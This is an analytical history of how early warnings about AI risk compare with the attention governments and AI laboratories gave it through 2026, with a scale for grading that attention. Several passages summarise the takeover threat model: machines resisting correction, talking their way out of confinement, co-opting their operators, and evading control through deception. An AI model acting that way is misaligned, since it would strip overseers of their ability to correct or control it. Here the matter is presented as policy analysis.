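# How Early Warnings About AI Risk Compared With Later Government and Laboratory Attention

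## The early warnings, and what counts as taking them seriously

Since the middle of the twentieth century, a small number of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have warned that machines more intelligent than people could escape human control. Safety advocates, who argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that work to prevent it should start early, have disagreed since about 2009 about whether and when governments and AI laboratories would take the danger seriously. Some expected that they never would, while others expected concern to rise as the machines improved. By December 2026, there are enough official reports, budgets, laws and company decisions to judge which group was closer.

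The feared danger starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do, and with more capable systems that would outdo humans at most of them. Making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend is the problem of alignment, and nobody has a dependable solution for systems of that kind. A system that pursues something else, and can foresee people trying to correct it, has a reason to stop them even if it does not hate people. The worst feared outcome is human extinction. Pulling the plug may not help. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1970) imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, ensures that they are well paid, and picks older men who do not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots and has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks".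 *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early thinking about AI risk, reprints the passage.

### From Turing to Bostrom

The fear that machines will take over is older than the computer. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and he recommended destroying all of them. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave the idea its modern form in 1951. He supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that our species would still feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Muehlhauser excerpts a blunter text from the same year, according to which the machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

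In 1950 Turing conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on machine thought. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, cites this remark in describing most work before 2000 as extremely speculative. The governments of the time should therefore be judged less harshly, because they had little to act on.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided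 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

I. J. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not simply a pessimist. In 1970 he hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he asked for an association to deal with the dangers. One appeared 21 years later if we count the Extropy Institute, a futurist group of 1991, or 30 years later if we count only the Singularity Institute of 2000.

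In 1966, a writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes, predicted that political leaders would slowly realize that superhuman machines were possible, but he did not expect this to make them careful. He thought any nation led by such a machine would rise to world domination, so some nation would build one, and the rest would have to hand over control too or submit.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reached a similar conclusion about rivalry. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. More cautiously, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press for a while, and the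 idea of such an event to become commonplace as it approached. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also distrusted confinement, because a mind running a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to think up "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He thought humans could choose only the initial conditions.

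Seven years later, Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, offered what amounts to a counterexample, a case in which competition did not stop a country from giving up a technology. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and his essay in the magazine *Wired* covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics. He argued for relinquishment, which meant giving up certain lines of research altogether. The United States had already done this with biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions, reasoning that they are hard to create but easy to copy, so a country that develops them arms its enemies. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed. But Joy himself saw the weakness of the comparison, which was that governments had built those weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies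 for profit. Checking that companies had really stopped would take inspection on an unprecedented scale.

Joy's view of how society would respond is unclear. He complained that humanity was entering the century with no plan and no brakes, that there is no profit in publicizing dangers, and that "we aren't trying yet". He noted that the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, began "roughly 15 years too late", and he thought efforts to address the new technologies were starting late too. Yet he said he saw a solid basis for hope. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions on whether the powerful would handle AI well, called Joy's predictions "somewhat mixed", which seems right.

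The first organisation along Good's lines began with nearly the opposite purpose. On 1 January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, announced *The Plan to Singularity*, a scheme for reaching superhuman AI with a target date of 2010. That July he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, later renamed MIRI, wrote in its 2024 strategy update that the founders had wanted to get to smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the matter and decided that he had been completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

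The institute's turn towards safety was less abrupt than that summary suggests. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official mission from the start was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. By 2001 Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, was analysing how to design a benevolent machine and how its psychology might differ from a human one. Safety was therefore on the agenda before 2003. What changed was the belief that an intelligent machine would become good without help. A later statement of purpose, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says the aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion and does not mention haste. The institute changed its name for a more practical reason. It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to the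 similarly named Singularity University, and MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to avoid confusion between the two.

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* with a major university press. *Machine Smart*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, observed that philosophers were now taking up a subject science fiction had long explored, and summarized Bostrom's conclusion as advice to be "damn careful" about what kind of intelligent machines people build. The argument applied even if the machines were decades away, because keeping them safe might be hard enough to justify starting work at once.

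### Danger, date and response

The early warnings contain three kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph. They claim that AI is dangerous, that it will arrive by a certain date, and that institutions will or will not do something about it. Each can be true while the others are false. Good was wrong to expect superhuman AI in the twentieth century, but that does not weaken his argument about machines designing machines. Yudkowsky's target date of 2010 passed without superhuman AI, while Vinge's outer limit of 2030 has not yet arrived. The accuracy of these dates does not show whether Cade was right about political leaders.

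Only the claim about response forecasts how governments and laboratories behave, so only that claim can be tested against what they did. The date matters to it because a forecast that governments will pay attention when AI visibly improves depends on the pace of improvement. If that pace is a surprise, the timing of the attention will be too. The danger itself remains in dispute, and passing laws against it would not show that it was real.

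### Why a warning that works looks like an error

A warning is a claim that harm will follow unless people act, whereas a prediction is an unconditional claim about what will happen, taking people's likely reactions into account.

Suppose an engineer warns a town council in January that the old footbridge will collapse under the regatta crowd in August unless someone replaces two corroded cables. The council replaces them in May. The crowd crosses safely in August, and the local paper reprints her letter under the headline "The collapse that never came". She was not wrong, because her warning was about the old cables, and the council had replaced them before the crowd crossed. But suppose she had also told her husband in January that the council would never find the money. That was a prediction, and it failed, possibly because her letter was so alarming.

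Much writing about AI could be either the letter or the remark to the husband. An author who wrote that governments would pay no attention to the arrival of AGI may have believed it, may have been trying to get their attention, or both. The wording at the time is the best guide, and an "unless" or an "if nothing changes" usually marks a warning. Vinge's sentence about frightened governments is an exception. It contains an "if", but it isn't a warning because he thought the outcome would be the same whatever governments did.

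The distinction also gives failed forecasters an easy excuse. Anyone who predicted neglect before governments acted can say afterwards that the prediction was a warning and that it worked. Sometimes that will be true, but to believe it, one would want to see that the original text made the prediction conditional, and some evidence that the text influenced the response, such as officials who cited it or hired its author. Without these, the forecaster simply misjudged people, perhaps through what Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias, the habit of underestimating how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see.

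### Five levels of attention

"Taking AI risk seriously" can mean anything from mentioning it in a minister's speech to leaving a data centre idle because of the danger. So two people can agree on everything a government has done and still disagree about whether it has taken the risk seriously. Dividing attention into five levels makes such claims easier to test.

| Attention level | What the institution does | Test an outsider can apply |
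|---|---|---|
| Mention | Names the danger in an official text or speech | Is there a dated sentence from someone with authority to speak for the institution? |
| Stated priority | Declares that it ought to act on the danger | Does the text make reducing the danger one of the institution's own aims? |
| Money and staff | Pays people to work on the danger | Is there a budget or a head count for this work, apart from AI in general? |
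| Binding rule | Places a duty on those who build or use AI | Could a court or regulator punish someone who broke the rule today? |
| Restraint at real cost | Gives up something valuable because of the danger, or makes others give it up | Can one name the delay, the lost revenue or the surrendered lead, and tie it to the danger? |

Every row concerns catastrophe from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Privacy laws and national plans to buy more chips do not count. Cade's political leaders, who understand that superhuman machines are possible and hurry to build one, would score zero.

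Institutions do not have to reach the levels in order. A company can halt a project in a country that has no AI law, and a parliament can pass a law without giving the regulator any staff. It also matters who acted, because a laboratory's caution is poor evidence about a forecast that concerned governments.

Some official reports are hard to classify because they bring up superintelligence only to conclude that it need not affect current policy, as the White House did in 2016. Such a report counts as a mention, because officials considered the danger and recorded a view, but it is also evidence that the danger was not a priority. Each mention should therefore be marked as for or against taking the danger seriously. A dismissive mention refutes the prediction that officials would never hear of the problem, and somewhat supports the prediction that they would hear of it and dismiss it.

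A voluntary pledge is a stated priority, however solemnly it is worded, if a signatory who ignores it faces only some embarrassment. A company that hires forty people to carry out its pledge has reached money and staff, and one that shelves a profitable product to keep its word has reached restraint, but both earn the grade through their later conduct. If a legislature later makes companies liable for breaking their published promises, the binding rule is that law, not the pledge.

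A law that has passed but is not yet in force has two relevant dates, the vote and the day it takes effect. The vote matters for judging forecasts about whether legislators would ever act. But the law imposes no duties until it takes effect, and a later majority can delay, weaken or repeal it before then, so it counts as a binding rule only from the day its duties apply. This is a strict reading, since companies often start to comply early. Counting from the vote would also be reasonable if done for every law.

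When a company halts its own training, as OpenAI did more than once in 2026, the halt can reach the highest level with no government involved, but two things need checking. The danger has to be the reason for the halt, or a substantial part of it, since laboratories also stop training runs because of faulty hardware or disappointing results. The company also has to give up something it would otherwise have had, which outsiders often struggle to establish when the company is their only source. The length of the halt and exactly what stopped should be recorded with the grade, because a pause of days and a permanent stop both belong in the bottom row of the table but are not equal.

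### Attention is not adequacy

A response can reach the highest level and still be inadequate, meaning that it fails to prevent the harm. The frightened governments Vinge describes pay full attention to the danger, and it makes no difference. His claim would be in doubt only if a rule or agreement actually stopped the technology, so speeches and safety budgets don't count against it. When Joy pressed knowledgeable people about the dangers, they answered as if awareness were enough, telling him that universities were full of bioethicists who studied such things all day long.

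The two judgments can diverge even within one organization. Looking back on 2023, MIRI reported that policymakers had been more receptive than it expected, but in the same document it judged that policy efforts of this kind were "very unlikely to save us".

People on all sides can inspect the evidence that governments and laboratories paid attention to AI risk. They mostly cannot tell whether the response was adequate, at least not in time, because that depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Measures that would be ample for an easy problem could be useless for a hard one, and researchers still disagree about the difficulty. A forecaster who said that governments would ignore AI, and who is then shown the laws they passed, may be tempted to reply that the laws are too weak. The forecaster may be right, but this is a new claim, and it supports the original forecast only if that forecast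 was about adequacy. Optimists may be tempted to conclude from the same laws that the problem is under control.

### What a vague forecast can be right about

A forecast can be scored exactly if it gives a date, a defined event and a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in 2015 one person gave a 70% chance, and another a 10% chance, that at least one national government would have a binding rule on advanced AI in force by 2025. If that happened, the first would score (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and the second (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. Scores over many forecasts help distinguish good judgment from luck.

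Hardly any of the early predictions about how society would respond were specific enough to test properly. "Governments will eventually act" can never be proved wrong because it gives no date. A single law could refute "governments will never act", but no amount of waiting could confirm it. Vague nouns also make predictions hard to test. If "elites" may mean ministers, chief executives or professors, some elite will have done what the forecaster expected.

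The remaining test is whether attention rose or fell, and whether it did so under the conditions the forecaster named. Even this test fails when an author suggests that attention could go either way. Either Joy's fear or his hope was bound to come true, so he deserves little credit for whichever did.

Two of the opinions in Muehlhauser's collection show that rising concern about AI does little to settle whether the response is adequate. The cryptographer Wei Dai, a pessimist, thought mainstream elites might scramble at the last minute to slow AI down and study how to control it, probably too late. Paul Christiano, an optimist, expected it to become clear some time ahead, "perhaps years", that AI able to compete with humans across the board was coming, and expected governments and researchers to grow more concerned as it did. Neither gave a date. Both allowed for concern to rise as such AI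 drew close, so a rise supports both views. They disagreed about whether it would come soon enough.

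## What governments did, 2016 to 2026

In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an early national report that openly discussed superhuman AI. Officials wrote that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy" (quoted in Engadget, *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI*, 2016). They thought general AI was decades away. They also argued that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to fix the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had and to fund long-term research.

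The officials knew the safety literature. MIRI (2016) pointed out in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* that they had discussed the open problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda from the same year, and had cited one of MIRI's papers. The report is therefore a dismissive but well-informed mention. President Obama was a little more open in an interview that MIRI excerpted. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching. He proposed to pay attention once there was something to measure, which is roughly how Paul Christiano had expected governments to behave.

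Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the White House officials had understated the impact of AI. They had reported that many people compare the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. Hibbard (2016) wrote in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the better comparison was the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

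European legislators were also cautious about endorsing warnings of AI risk. A 2016 draft of the European Parliament's resolution on robotics warned that AI might threaten humanity's ability to control its creation and even to survive. The text members adopted in February 2017 kept only the statement that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

The British government went further in September 2021. Its *National AI Strategy* said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and assigned the Office for AI to coordinate work across government to assess it. This risk was a stated but minor priority. Most of the strategy concerns computing power, finance, trade and the use of AI in health care and energy, and the part on long-term risk starts on page 60, two pages before "Next steps".

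### The peak of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months senior politicians were discussing human extinction in public, though they sometimes misunderstood what witnesses meant. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a federal agency to license the most powerful models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but supposed that Altman had been thinking of jobs. In July, Blumenthal's subcommittee called Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who had warned about loss of control, to testify. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority,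 repeating a statement that hundreds of researchers and executives had signed in May.

Between September and December 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. The title of the eighth included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In the roadmap that followed in May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues asked for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI innovation. They left any rules on catastrophic risk to the Senate's committees, and no law on it resulted.

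President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The reports had to include the results of safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control by deception, so it covered the danger at issue here. In January 2024 the White House announced that it was compelling these reports.

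Lawyers and journalists have since described Biden's order differently. Cameron (2026) called Biden's approach voluntary in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, while Linklaters wrote in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* that the order had imposed testing and reporting requirements. Linklaters is right about the order, although "voluntary" fits the promises that Biden obtained from companies in July 2023. The order was binding but narrow, because a company had to tell the government what it was building and could then go on building it.

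Two days after Biden signed the order, the AI Safety Summit convened by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, began at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The causes they listed included "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Diplomats had adopted the vocabulary of a research field that had consisted of a few dozen people ten years earlier.

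The first AI safety institutes, in Britain and the United States, date from the same week. Britain built its institute out of a taskforce that had £100 million in initial funding, and hired researchers from the leading laboratories. The United States set up a smaller institute in the Commerce Department, and Congress later set aside up to $10 million for it. These were the first government bodies whose main work was testing advanced AI for dangers of this kind, and both governments committed money and staff to it.

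### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued those who did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that its coverage depended only on a model's size and cost, so it might miss smaller models that were equally dangerous. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Because he acknowledged the danger but rejected the bill, the episode counts only as a mention in favour.

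Britain's new Labour government promised in July 2024 to pass a law regulating developers of the most powerful AI models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

Government attention to AI risk fell most sharply in the United States. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. At the AI Action Summit in Paris three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the other delegations that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration, but for different reasons. British officials complained, among other things, that the text did too little on national security.

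That same week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would stop working on bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on crime, weapons and other serious harms. It kept its staff and went on testing frontier models, the most capable of the day. There is therefore only weak evidence that the change was a demotion, as many safety advocates believed. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a brief that leaned more towards helping industry.

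The names of the international summits reflect the same decline. Governments met for an AI Safety Summit in 2023, an AI Seoul Summit in 2024, an AI Action Summit in 2025 and an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, described a shift towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, and added that the US federal government was actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against such state laws. The law firm Pillsbury reported that the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress did little in either direction. Its main AI measures in December 2025 concerned the armed forces and children's online safety, according to Tech Policy Press's *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

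### The laws that passed anyway

While national leaders were losing interest, the first lasting rules were taking effect. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added them in 2023, after ChatGPT was released. The act became law in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though the Commission could not impose fines under these rules until August 2026. Developers must evaluate any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The legislators borrowed the Bletchley phrase about control and alignment for the act's preamble.

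In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The state's main concession after SB 1047 was that the law does not require the plan to be adequate.

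New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state had opened registration by November 2026, according to The Paypers' report *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, so neither law is binding as of December 2026. The Illinois audits start in 2028.

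CSIS saw an emerging consensus in these laws around requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks. That consensus covers disclosure, but of the duties in force by December 2026, only the European ones require a company to reduce a risk regardless of what its own plan requires, and none prohibits it from building a more capable model.

### Washington changes course in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dated a "remarkable shift" in American policy to that month. Until then, he wrote, the White House had dismissed national security risks from AI and had engaged with the issue mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

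On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before release. It also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would find and repair software vulnerabilities. Cameron noted that Trump had only recently backed away from an earlier draft order on AI safety. The order expressly disclaims any power to create licences or permits for AI models, a point Alston & Bird stressed in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, criticized the order for what it still lets companies release (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

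Within two weeks, the government went beyond voluntary measures. It issued a directive blocking foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) described this as an effective ban by the Commerce Department. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

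This is the decade's strongest candidate for a government reaching the highest level, restraint at real cost. A company withdrew two finished products just after launch, and officials linked their scrutiny to the danger that hackers could use such models to attack critical computer networks. But a ban on foreign users works much like an export control, which a government can impose on a technology it wants more of. The feared event was also an attack by people using a machine, rather than a machine taking control as Turing and Good had imagined. The episode disproved the prediction that governments would never hold back a powerful model for safety's sake, but it is only weak evidence against the narrower prediction that they would never do so to prevent loss of control.

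The arrangement that replaced the ban is hard to classify. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, a decision the laboratories had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system under a framework that the administration had not published. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, or whether anyone could punish a company for ignoring it, so it does not count as a binding rule. It probably has much of the effect of one as long as companies think refusing would be worse for them than complying.

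In public, meanwhile, the administration preferred promises. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the industry at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Trump called it morally binding, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a start. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He meant the new term as praise, so the change is not evidence of concern.

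In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported January dates for control standards and board reviews. The deadlines make these promises easier to check, but the accord is still a stated priority, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) repeated Semafor's description of it as nonbinding.

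### The bills in Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, citing a tally by the Brennan Center for Justice, reports that none of the more than 150 AI-related bills before the Congress of 2023 and 2024 became law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. That week Blumenthal, the senator who had asked Altman about jobs, and the Republican Josh Hawley were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

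The bills' contents have changed faster than their chances of passing. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. One safety group complained that the draft did too little against the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance because it suspended state laws. On 23 July the two sponsors introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expressed surprise that this had taken only seven weeks.

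By 4 December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalize what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and have models tested even before internal use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Its most far-reaching clause would let CAISI, the renamed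 safety institute, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research.

One Republican backs the SAFE AI Act, and none formally backs the other two bills. Most of that act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the current pace of progress. They still call the bills an immensely positive sign, because vague calls for action have become legislative text. The three proposals show what some members want, but Congress as an institution has not moved past mentioning the danger.

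### Declarations, and a Chinese essay

On 16 September 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem. On 23 November, at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, he asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Although the summit's title included the word "safety" again, its call to action was mostly about investment in AI capacity for poorer countries.

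The next day Guterres took the matter to the Security Council, where he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways of verifying risks, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He can put a danger on the agenda but cannot make states act on it.

President Macron's Paris Call of 9 November has a narrower set of backers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text published by the Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), mentions safe adoption and shared responsibility alongside innovation. The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The Dutch government rightly filed its copy,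 *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), under "diplomatic statement". CeSIA, a French safety group, said that the call is weak, which seems fair, since it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

In China, the Communist Party called for a system of AI safety supervision in July 2024, and a government-backed framework that September listed loss of human control over AI as a future risk. An essay in the party's theory journal *Qiushi* used much stronger language in November 2026. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", Good's phrase from 1965, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative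 outlet. The essay is not government policy, but China's economic planning agency also said in November that the country intended to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards.

### What the counts measure

The best-known measure of political attention to AI is in Stanford University's annual *AI Index*, which counts mentions of "artificial intelligence", in the local language, in the published proceedings of national parliaments. The 2025 edition covers 75 countries and reports 1,557 mentions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21.3%. The 2024 total was more than nine times that of 2016. An earlier edition reported 2,175 mentions for 2023, so figures from different editions can't safely be combined into one series.

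In this series, a debate about farm robots counts as much as one about extinction. The same edition found that American states passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 in 2023, and that federal agencies issued 59 AI-related regulations, up from 25. All these numbers rose in the year Newsom vetoed SB 1047, when interest in catastrophic risk was starting to fade. They show that AI was becoming an ordinary subject of politics. The dated events are better evidence for the narrower question, even though someone has to choose and grade them by hand.

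### Too much attention, or too little law

Some critics thought that governments gave speculative dangers far too much weight in 2023. That June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred civil society groups and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that it was a missed opportunity because it shut out workers and communities that AI was already affecting. Kamala Harris, then vice president, made a similar point in London during the summit. She asked, when an old man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, argued that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to obtain rules that would burden their open-source competitors.

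The complaint fits Bletchley, which focused mainly on extreme risk, but it fits the rest of 2023 poorly. One of the nine Insight Forums had "doomsday" in its title, while others dealt with work, elections, privacy and copyright. Most of Biden's long order concerned matters such as discrimination, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI, and most of the EU act regulates uses like hiring and policing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea of distraction directly, using survey experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people worry more about it and did not make them worry less about present harms. This is only partial evidence about governments, because the participants were members of the public, while ministers have limited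 time and may have to choose between issues.

The critics had a stronger case about the evidence. In 2023 officials relied largely on expert opinion, because hardly anyone had seen a deployed model do something dangerous against its makers' wishes. People can reasonably disagree about how much weight such opinion deserves.

Safety advocates make the opposite complaint, that very little of the talk became law. The record mostly supports them. The one early American rule lasted less than fifteen months, the British bill had not appeared by the end of 2025, and ten years after the White House report the United States has no federal statute on the subject. The legal duties that do exist mainly require companies to test, report and publish. The two complaints can both be true, because one is about speeches and summits and the other is about statutes. Catastrophic risk had a large share of the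 speeches and summits in 2023, but a small share of the statutes in every year.

The table gives the main events in order.

| Date | Event | Attention level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | White House report on AI | Mention, against | Historical report |
| September 2021 | UK *National AI Strategy* | Stated priority | Policy paper |
| May to December 2023 | US Senate hearings and Insight Forums | Mention, for | No law followed |
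| 30 October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Binding rule, on reporting | Ended 20 January 2025 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Stated priority | Declaration |
| November 2023 | UK and US safety institutes | Money and staff | Both active under new names |
| 29 September 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 | Mention, for | Dead bill |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit | Mention, against (United States) | Declaration without US or UK |
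| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Binding rule | Law, with fines possible since August 2026 |
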